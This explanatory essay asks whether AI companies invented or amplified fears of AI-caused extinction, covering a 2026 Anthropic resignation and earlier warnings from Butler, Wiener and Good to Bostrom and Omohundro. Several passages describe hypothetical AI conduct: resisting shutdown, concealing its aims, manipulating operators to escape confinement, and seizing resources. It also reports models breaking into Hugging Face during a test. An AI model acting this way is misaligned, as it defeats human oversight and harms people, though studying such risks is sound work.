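# Did AI companies shape the history of AI extinction concerns?

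## The four claims and how to test them

Some critics of the technology industry say AI companies invented, or at least exaggerated, the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, because the fear makes their products look powerful. Others respond that people were giving the same warning long before these companies existed. Researchers and journalists had argued about this for years before a resignation in September 2026 brought the argument to a much larger audience.

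On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on X that he was leaving. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026), and that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His complaint about the companies' safety work, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was that it is no match for the pressure around it, not that it is fake. He also wrote that this fear was not a marketing stunt, since many executives and senior researchers admit it in private but choose their words to sound reasonable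 in the press. The Turkish daily Yeniçağ printed that passage with the rest of the thread in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), then backed him in public. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said his post made the warning "vastly more explosive". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned (Ana Maria Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree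 with him" and did not disown any of these statements. He then published a plan to keep building AI, as the blogger paddo noted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

None of this was new as an argument. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier departures or mass statements of the same kind since 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with the complaint that safety had taken a back seat to products, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days, and by September 13 paddo put the figure at 169 million, 28 times Leike's. (X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so these are not numbers of people.)

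The difference between Sharma's and Coxon's audiences matters for any theory about marketing. They left the same company seven months apart with much the same message, but Coxon drew at least a hundred times as many views. Anthropic's wishes, whatever they were, explain very little of that difference. Lichtenberg attributes it to the public mood. American opinion had turned sharply against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to think badly of AI companies. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence behind it. A cascade spreads true warnings as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his claims.

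Two readings of the episode appeared within the week. One took the alarm as sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an ordinary manager, who uses AI for searches and emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches the models improve every day and regards the danger as plain reality. Coxon had also given up money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also took Hubinger at his word, but was appalled by him.

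The other reading was that the warnings were advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the whole episode as a "doom loop". The market events that followed are hard to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a 2026 listing of his company inadvisable, citing safety worries as the main reason, while Anthropic's plans went ahead. The Israeli business daily Globes, in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, left open whether OpenAI had meant to wait anyway.

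### What the concern is, and when the companies began

The extinction concern is the claim that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known version. He starts from the premise that a system can become very capable without acquiring the goals its designers intended. He argues that nearly any goal then gives such a system reasons to gather resources, resist changes to the goal and stop people from switching it off. If it can foresee that people would interfere, it also has reason to hide what it is doing until they can't stop it. In Bostrom's illustration, a company tells a superintelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible. Although nobody designed the system to be malicious, it converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips.

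The extinction concern is narrower than "AI risk". People who quote odds of catastrophe, or p(doom), often have different events in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Axios sets this beside Amodei's figure of 25 per cent, but his is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something well short of extinction. Criminals using AI to design a pathogen, biased hiring software and deepfakes are separate worries. Fiction about machines has always included machines that misbehave, so anyone who wants to date the extinction concern has to look for the specific claim about loss of control.

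DeepMind began in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Most of their rivals in general-purpose AI are younger, except for the large technology firms that moved into the field. Evidence that the companies did not invent the concern therefore has to date from before 2010. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell (2026) recalls months spent in San Francisco, London and Oxford a little over a decade ago among people convinced that AI would probably destroy humanity unless someone put safeguards in place. He is a good witness because he did not believe them then and is hardly their advocate now. His account shows that people held this fear before AI had much of a place in ordinary life and before there were chatbots to sell. But he met them several years after DeepMind was founded, so showing that the fear predates the companies requires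 older texts, of which there are many.

### Who claims what

Four different claims travel together in this debate, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

The invention claim is that AI companies or their chief executives originated the extinction concern. Hardly anyone says this so directly. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, probably comes nearest in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He begins with the American cigarette executives who met in December 1953 and decided to cast doubt on the harms of smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead make present harms look small by drawing attention to enormous future ones. As evidence, he writes that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission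 documents from 2021 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about extinction, and by September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating its words and praising the American companies' voluntary rules.

Even if Kayser-Bril's reading of those documents is right, the comparison shows when the concern reached government offices, not where it originated. He more or less concedes this. He writes that the executives lean on popular images from *Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), and he thinks it more likely that they saw the power of an existing narrative and amplified it than that they agreed on a plan in a secret meeting.

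The amplification claim, that the concern predates AI companies but they spread it because they profit from it, has by far the most defenders. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are telling the world that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. He calls this criti-hype. Doug Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", and that the writer Cory Doctorow took it up in 2021. Doctorow's usual example is Meta. Critics who denounce Mark Zuckerberg for owning a machine that controls minds have accepted his own pitch to advertisers and investors. A critic can engage in criti-hype in good faith by believing the seller's account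 of the product.

Seymour adds that the danger becomes the reason to build, on the argument that careful companies that slow down would leave the field to careless ones (summarised in the Italian weekly Internazionale, *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni*, 2026). He thinks people exaggerate particular incidents in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Seymour writes that the models had tools for acting online and their testers had loosened the restrictions, so they did what their operators had set them up to do, and that talk of an escape only improved their reputation.

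Others reach the same conclusion with shorter arguments. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, asks readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading, and argues that tales of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, ties the warnings to the coming share sales and to executives' hopes of writing their own regulation. The suspicion about regulation is also popular on the right and among investors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that company heads who ask for AI rules stand to gain from rules that keep newcomers out, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have both voiced similar suspicions. But neither the right nor the left has a settled position. Cruz was calling the risk "scary as hell" within about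 two days of Coxon's post. On the left, a second article from the same month, Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), treats the threats from AI as major, and Zeteo ran an essay by Nate Soares on the opposite side the day before it published Marx's.

The paid-origins claim is that the first thinkers to write about AI risk promoted the commercial interests of their funders. It concerns an earlier period and a different set of people. Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, comes close to making this claim when he describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for two decades, as one of the people who supplied the AI industry's intellectual underpinnings. But a writer can inspire an industry without being paid by it, even one he detests. Supporting the claim would require evidence of a funder with something to sell and a writer whose work helped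 sell it. A New Lines Magazine writer at least pointed to a funder by calling the Future of Life Institute an "Elon Musk-backed nonprofit", but the institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development dates from March 2023, much too late to count as an origin.

The rewriting claim is that people with industry ties now tell the history of the concern in a way that suits those ties. It comes up when people answer the corporate-origin story, as the AI researcher Katja Grace has done. It is an easy accusation to make, because nearly everyone who knows the history well has worked for, taken money from or fallen out with somebody in it. A mistake alone is not enough to support the claim. For example, paddo, writing five days after the resignation, reported Hubinger's estimate as more than 10 per cent "this decade", when Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which is roughly twice as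 long. That mistake can be explained without a motive. Details change in retelling, so the rewriting claim is only interesting if people with a commercial stake (pay, shares, funding or sales that depend on an AI business) change them in a particular direction.

Those who reject the corporate story mostly dispute the invention claim. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since he had worked in the field before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and the concerns go back decades (transcript at openparliament.ca). *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares write that they and other researchers were warning against a race to smarter-than-human AI years before the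 companies began, and had nothing to gain from them commercially.

If the dates show that the fear predates the companies, the invention claim is false. The amplification claim could still be true, because companies can make use of an old fear. Seymour himself traces the idea to Bostrom and says that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI. Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. The two men disagree less about the history than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree about how much of today's alarm is explained by the companies' interests, and quoting old books can't settle that.

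### What would count as evidence

Each claim needs its own test, preferably chosen before looking at the results. Otherwise a critic can treat a company's loud warnings as marketing and its silence as a cover-up. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, that would count against the amplification claim, at least for statements to the press. A critic who still holds the claim should then say in which other setting companies amplify these fears, and test the claim there.

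| Claim | What one should find if it is true | What would refute it | Records that can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: AI companies or their chiefs originated the concern | No full statement of it before 2010 by anyone outside the future companies; later authors who take it from company heads | One dated text from before 2010, by an author with no part in these companies, in which machines more capable than people escape control and end humanity | Books, papers, lectures and magazine articles with secure dates |
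| Amplification: the concern is older, but companies spread it because it pays | Companies that stress extinction where this brings money or favourable rules and go quiet where it costs them; public attention that follows their statements | Companies that play extinction down to customers, investors and lawmakers; attention that rises without them; audiences whom the warnings put off | Speeches and filings sorted by audience, lobbying records, news counts, surveys and experiments |
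| Paid origins: early risk thinkers promoted their funders' commercial interests | Money from people with a stake in AI that arrives before the views do, and writings that serve the stake | Views on paper before the money came; funders without a stake; grantees who argued against what their funders were building | Tax filings, grant lists and donor records, read beside dated texts |
| Rewriting: people with industry ties tell the history to suit those ties | Errors in later accounts that lean towards the teller's interest, and lean further than those of tellers without ties | Accounts by people with ties that match the older texts, or errors just as common and just as slanted among the rest | Later books, films and testimony, checked against older texts and against disclosures of jobs, shares and grants |

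The invention claim is the easiest of the four to refute, because a single document can do it. The amplification claim comes in degrees. Companies could be responsible for a tenth of the attention the extinction concern now gets, or for most of it, and could have drawn that attention deliberately or by accident. No single document can refute this claim. A memo in which an executive proposes to frighten investors might seem to confirm it, but only for one firm at one time. The claims about money and about historians fall in between, because the records exist but someone still has to judge whether a text served an interest.

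The claims can also be true or false in nearly any combination. A concern could have independent origins, attract rich backers with an interest in it, spread through corporate publicity, and still have honest historians. It could also have started with paid writers whom the companies later found embarrassing.

### Three ways to go wrong

The most common mistake is to infer a motive from a benefit. A columnist for The Daily Wire complained that Coxon never explains how an AI gets from hacking a website to destroying humanity, and said the omission makes one wonder about an ulterior motive. When Sharma resigned in February, a writer for PC Gamer joked that perhaps his stock had just vested. Both writers suggest a motive by pointing to something the person might gain. But people also benefit from things they would have done anyway. Soares sells a book about the danger and Marx hosts a podcast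 that is sceptical of the industry. Both gain from being heard, but that doesn't show that either is insincere. Kayser-Bril makes a better kind of argument when he says that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a Californian high-speed railway. Past conduct is some evidence of motive if the earlier case is well attested. What people wrote to one another when they did not expect an audience is better evidence.

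Concluding that a claim is false because someone had a motive to make it is an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by who first made it or why. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." Tobacco executives had every reason to call cigarettes safe, but the way to find out whether they were safe was to study lungs. Motive does matter when we rely on testimony, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it tells us a little about how far to trust chief executives. Someone who accepts a risk estimate purely on Hubinger's authority, without any view of the reasoning, should give it less weight because Hubinger has an interest, just as a juror would. This doesn't apply to people who have followed the argument from Bostrom's premises, because they aren't relying on Hubinger's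 word.

Besides questioning motives, Seymour argues that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. He says that talk of its goals merely describes regularities in its output, and that alarmists then treat those regularities as a cause that can generate new goals. This argument is about machines, so whether it is right does not depend on the motives of AI executives.

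The companies' defenders commit the reverse fallacy when they treat the age of the fear as evidence that it is sound. Many prophecies of the end of the world are much older than computing. If Krueger's dates are right, they show that the publicity story is wrong about where the fear came from, but they are not evidence about how likely extinction is.

The last mistake is to treat sincerity and self-interest as alternatives. The ordinary case may well be someone who believes the warning, profits from it and has found a reason why the two go together. Newport leaves this case out in *Dear AI Companies*. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should be using every resource they have to stop the other laboratories, and that if they don't, they are turning the anxiety of millions into money for a few shareholders, which he finds equally monstrous. This has some force as a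 moral criticism, but it doesn't describe the people Krueger and Coxon write about. Krueger told the Canadian committee that company leaders are scared of what they are building, convinced that someone else will build it if they don't, and keen to make a great deal of money. Coxon similarly wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risk well but race anyway because they expect nobody else to behave responsibly.

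Companies can mix the two without anyone intending it. Suppose a firm hires people who believe AI could end the world, because they are the ones who think the work is worth doing, and their beliefs make good publicity. Every warning is then sincere, and the firm still gains from all of them. Seymour says he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon or Hubinger, and he can still hold the whole amplification claim. Proving that the researchers are sincere would not refute it.

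### How far a warning should move anyone

Sincerity still matters, above all to listeners who have nothing but the speaker's word, and there is a standard way to reason about it. Take two possibilities about someone who has issued a warning: the speaker believes it, or does not. (A believer may also want money, so the split is between belief and disbelief and leaves greed out of it.) The odds of belief are the probability that the speaker believes the warning divided by the probability that he doesn't. When evidence comes in, Bayes' rule says to multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence from a believer divided by the chance of seeing it from a non-believer:

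new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the speaker believes) ÷ P(evidence if the speaker does not)

Suppose an executive warns of extinction a few weeks before his company sells shares. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. If he believes the warning, he might give it then because he thinks the matter is urgent and reporters are listening. Say the chance of that is 40 per cent, and the chance that a cynic who thinks fear sells would do the same is 50 per cent. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. A listener who began at even odds that the executive was a believer now has odds of 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44 per cent. Critics who find the timing damning and admirers who find the candour moving have therefore both learned almost nothing about whether he believes what he said.

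Now suppose an employee gives up shares worth a fortune in order to give the same warning. Say 10 per cent of people in her position who believe the warning would do this, and 1 per cent of those who don't, who might be leaving for other reasons and want a good story. Her action is then 10 times as likely if she believes the warning, so even odds that she believes it become 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. Both chances are small, but only their ratio affects the result.

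| Invented case | Chance if the speaker believes it | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free warning just before a share sale | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 44% | 17% |
| Warning that costs the speaker a fortune | 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| Costly warning, but with fame or other gains in prospect | 10% | 5% | 2 | 67% | 33% |

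The bottom row is there because costly acts often bring benefits too. A resignation can bring a book contract, a new job or many followers, and each of these raises the chance that a non-believer would also resign. Coxon's case probably belongs between the two costly rows. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned his shares. As he told Axios, he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Nobody has published the value of what he gave up. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company too of gambling with people's lives, and it would be hard to argue that this was a way to raise the price of its shares. The researchers who had left Google over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares, so they gave up less of what they had already earned.

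A listener can't simply multiply the ratios from different speakers, either. Hubinger, Marks and the other colleagues who backed Coxon work in the same place, talk to one another and wrote in answer to the same post. Treating their statements as independent would count much of the same evidence several times. And a high ratio for an employee who quits is evidence only about that employee's beliefs. The beliefs of the executives who stay have to be judged from their own conduct and letters.

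Hubinger's own case is hard to classify. He kept his job, which points towards the table's row for statements that carry little risk. But weeks before the share sale, he said publicly that his employer did not know how to control what it was trying to build, and a company does not usually want prospective shareholders to hear that from the head of a research team. If such statements attract buyers, his post carried little risk and is weak evidence of what he believes. It is much stronger evidence if they frighten buyers off, because it then harmed the company and perhaps him. The amplification claim depends on the assumption that such statements attract buyers.

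## Warnings published before the AI companies existed

Old warnings about machines are easy to find, but most contain only part of the extinction concern, so their exact wording matters. The claim that AI companies invented the concern fails only if a text from before 2010 contains all of it. Some writers predicted displacement, in which machines would take over people's work or replace them as the cleverest beings on Earth, but people would go on living. Others predicted a loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop a machine that was doing harm. That harm can be purely financial, as in one of the best-known examples from 1960.

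### Butler and Turing

People usually trace the fear back to a letter signed "Cellarius", which The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on June 13, 1863. Samuel Butler wrote it. He was a young Englishman who farmed sheep in the colony and, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, had got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler applied evolution to machinery. He thought machines were improving so fast that people were creating their own successors and would in time become "the inferior race". He proposed destroying every machine immediately.

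Butler predicted that machines would displace people, but not that anyone would die. He expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and supposed that people would probably be better off as well-kept animals than in their wild state. People now tend to read him as predicting doom, as in Slashdot's headline *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. It's also unclear how seriously he meant the prediction, since two years later he published a piece in the same newspaper that treated machines as extra limbs of the human body.

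Alan Turing took up the idea once real computers existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that machines could learn from experience and that, once they had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler had worked his letter. He didn't say what the machines would do once they had control. In another BBC talk that year, he said that even if people could keep the machines in their place, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

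### Good adds extinction

In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better machine, which could then do the same. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The lecture is hard to find, but two later works quote this passage: *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted in 2012 while running Yudkowsky's institute, and *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient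 Giving.

Good gave no probabilities, and he described a very good possible outcome as well as the bad one. But he set out every part of the extinction concern 51 years before DeepMind was founded, which refutes the claim that AI companies invented it.

Good was a British government scientist, but he gave the lecture at IBM, and IBM's research centre issued it as a report. The report would have been strange marketing, though its origin could be used to argue that a computer company started the fear. Few people outside the laboratory would have seen it, and IBM's public message in those years was the opposite.

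Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is much better known but in one respect less of a warning. Good opens by saying that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, which he defines as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. He raises the control problem in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The article is therefore the wrong one to cite alone for the age of the extinction concern.

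By 1970 Good was more worried. Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power, and he explained why this might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who wouldn't fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. He wrote of people becoming "redundant and ultimately extinct", and asked for an association to study safeguards, hoping people would discuss them thoroughly by 1980. He also judged that a world containing only unconscious machines would be preferable to many past societies, because those had contained more misery than happiness.

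### Wiener's argument in *Science*

Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave a lecture in Chicago on December 27, 1959, and the journal Science published a version on May 6, 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by challenging the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody hasn't put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener wrote that this assumption was why so many had dismissed Butler.

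He objected that machines act faster than people think. Engineers may eventually understand any machine they have built, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner, just as a driver who reacts too slowly can hit a wall before stopping the car.

Wiener turned next to machines that learn, using evidence from IBM. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops now and then to examine the record of earlier games, works out which weights would have fitted the games that were won, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could beat the person who had written it. He concluded that such machines "most definitely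 escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

He then imagined using the method in a nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would have wiped out humanity first, so the machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while sacrificing everything people cared about, including "national survival".

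Wiener compared the more general problem behind this to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the two conflict. Even an obedient machine can do damage by taking its instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's own example is a bottle factory instructed to produce as much as possible, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. When people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

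Wiener carefully describes loss of control, and his bottle factory is a small version of Bostrom's paper clips. But he does not yet warn of human extinction. The worst that any of his machines does is destroy a country, and he expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level "for a long time at least".

He went further four years later in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. Asked whether machines could declare war and doom all mankind, he answered, "If we let them." He still blamed people. If they turned out to be less clever than their machines, he said, that would be suicide and not assassination. He called robots taking over the earth science fiction unless people left everything to "Tin Mike". He died about three weeks after the interview appeared.

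### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in Science on September 16, 1960. His reply, as excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, restates the belief that Wiener had asked people to drop. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

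Samuel was right about his own program, and Wiener's language about escape was exaggerated. The program escaped Samuel's control only in the sense that it found moves he wouldn't have found. It could do nothing but play checkers, and he could turn it off.

But the bottle factory has no will either. It ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do, so Samuel's main point doesn't refute the example. He may also have conceded more than he realized when he mentioned subsidiary intentions, which are the subject of Bostrom's argument. A machine that has to produce bottles needs glass and needs to stay switched on, whether or not its programmer thought about either.

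Samuel repeated his view for years. His article *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), which names IBM as his employer, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later, as a consultant to IBM's director of research, he was the main reassuring voice in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in Fortune. The feature opened with the ancient fear that devices might "overwhelm and even destroy man himself", but extinction was not among the three serious fears about computers it went on to list. Those were mass unemployment, people sinking into a humiliating inferiority, and people leaving moral and social decisions to machines.

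Samuel told Burck that machines would one day program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But people would first have to show them how, which would require still greater understanding, so people would stay ahead of the machines. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that such a machine would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection. He miscalculated, because at those prices ten billion cells with 10,000 connections each, the article's highest figure, would cost about $1 trillion, a millionth as much.

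Samuel apparently meant what he had said at IBM, even though his opinion matched his financial interest. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He had been at Stanford for about 15 years by then, which is some evidence that he had not just been protecting IBM's business. Critics of today's warnings make the same inference from benefit to motive.

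### IBM and the "giant brain"

Samuel's view suited a computer industry with an image problem. In 1949 the consultant Edmund Berkeley had called his popular book about computers *Giant Brains*, and magazines took up the phrase. Time asked whether man could build a superman, and Collier's asked whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers. Sellers had helped create this image. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, consultants assured executives in the early 1950s that the machines would match and then surpass people at a range of business tasks.

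In the summer of 2000, Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history at Penn State, found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives in Somers, New York. The material was full of unease about computers. One cartoon from the period shows an executive looking tearfully at a button that does the job he had when he joined the firm. Yood argues that the image of a thinking machine frightened office workers so much that the whole business-machine industry had to run a publicity campaign against it, which included testimony before Congress.

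Yood describes this as an answer to the fear for jobs. He cites a 1961 government study in which 20 companies had installed large computers, affecting 2,800 employees, and had laid off nine. He adds that this figure makes the companies look better than they should, since some of them moved people to other departments or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. He doesn't mention anyone worrying about extinction or anyone in the industry denying it.

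In *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2010) sees the comedy *Desk Set* (1957) as part of an effort IBM had begun in the early 1950s to persuade the public that computers would not "take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants". IBM partly sponsored the film, lent the equipment, and supplied and trained people to run it. Katharine Hepburn plays a librarian who suspects that a new computer will cost her and her colleagues their jobs. The computer turns out to be useful but not very intelligent, and it malfunctions when a technician confuses Corfu with "curfew". The reassurance was mainly about work, but it also addressed the fear that computers would take control.

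This matters for the amplification claim because it's an early case of computer companies deciding which message would sell. They wanted customers to think the machines were very capable but harmless, and evidently believed that fear reduced sales. AI companies may not believe the same now, since they are addressing investors who want to own the most powerful technology in the world, rather than nervous offices leasing tabulating equipment. But the case does show that frightening the public isn't always good for a computer company.

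### Did IBM give its salesmen a slogan?

A livelier story about IBM is poorly sourced. According to Rozek (2014), in *As I See It*, a column for the trade newsletter IT Jungle, Nathaniel Rochester, the chief engineer of the IBM 701 computer, came back from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where researchers launched artificial intelligence as a field, saying that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In this account, customers were frightened and stopped ordering the 701. IBM then suspended its AI research and sent out its sales staff with the message that "computers can only do what we program them to do".

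Rozek was writing 58 years after the event and names no source, and several details are wrong or doubtful. IBM built only nineteen 701s, according to *The machine that built IBM* (2026), and announced the successor, the 704, in 1954, so there can't have been many orders left to lose by the time of the workshop. The prediction about 20 years is a sentence Herbert Simon published in the 1960s. Rozek also says Rochester asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $7,000 in 1956. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the mathematician John McCarthy approached the foundation, four researchers submitted the proposal in September 1955, and the grant was $7,500.

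The claim that IBM's interest in AI cooled after a promising start has better support. The National Academies confirm it and add that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, but they don't connect this with frightened customers. The introductory book *Artificial Intelligence* reports that IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson Sr., worried that the checkers program would saddle the company with the image of a menacing "thinking machine". But John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum wrote in their 1990 obituary of Samuel that Watson predicted that demonstrating the program would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, and that it did.

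The idea behind the slogan was common at the time. Samuel defended much the same idea in Science, and Wiener had already described it as the attitude of the man in the street. It is also far older than IBM. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. IBM may well have told its salesmen to say something similar, but establishing that would require a dated memo or sales manual rather than a column like Rozek's.

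### From Vinge to Omohundro

In the 1990s and 2000s, writers began to treat extinction by AI as a subject in its own right rather than mention it in passing. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented a paper called *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years and that the human era would end soon afterwards, meaning that people would no longer be in charge of events. He named physical extinction as one of several possibilities. He also argued that confining a superhuman machine was impractical, comparing it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to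 set them free.

Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in Wired in April 2000. Joy discussed robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He feared that robots would outcompete people and replace them as a species. He was equally afraid that small groups would use the new knowledge to kill on a huge scale, a danger that doesn't require machines to escape control. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

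Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, a long technical proposal for giving an AI goals that are good for people. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection, he argued that an AI could destroy humanity without hostility, because people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

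Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists ways in which humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects. One is a badly programmed superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom's paper clip example was in print by 2003.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) supplied a part of the argument that the other warnings had mostly assumed. He considered a chess-playing robot that pursues its goal efficiently and was built without special precautions. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because more computers would help it play better. These are examples of what Samuel had called subsidiary intentions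 half a century earlier. Omohundro warned of loss of control but did not forecast extinction.

| Date | Author | Claim | Employer | Commercial stake, and which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
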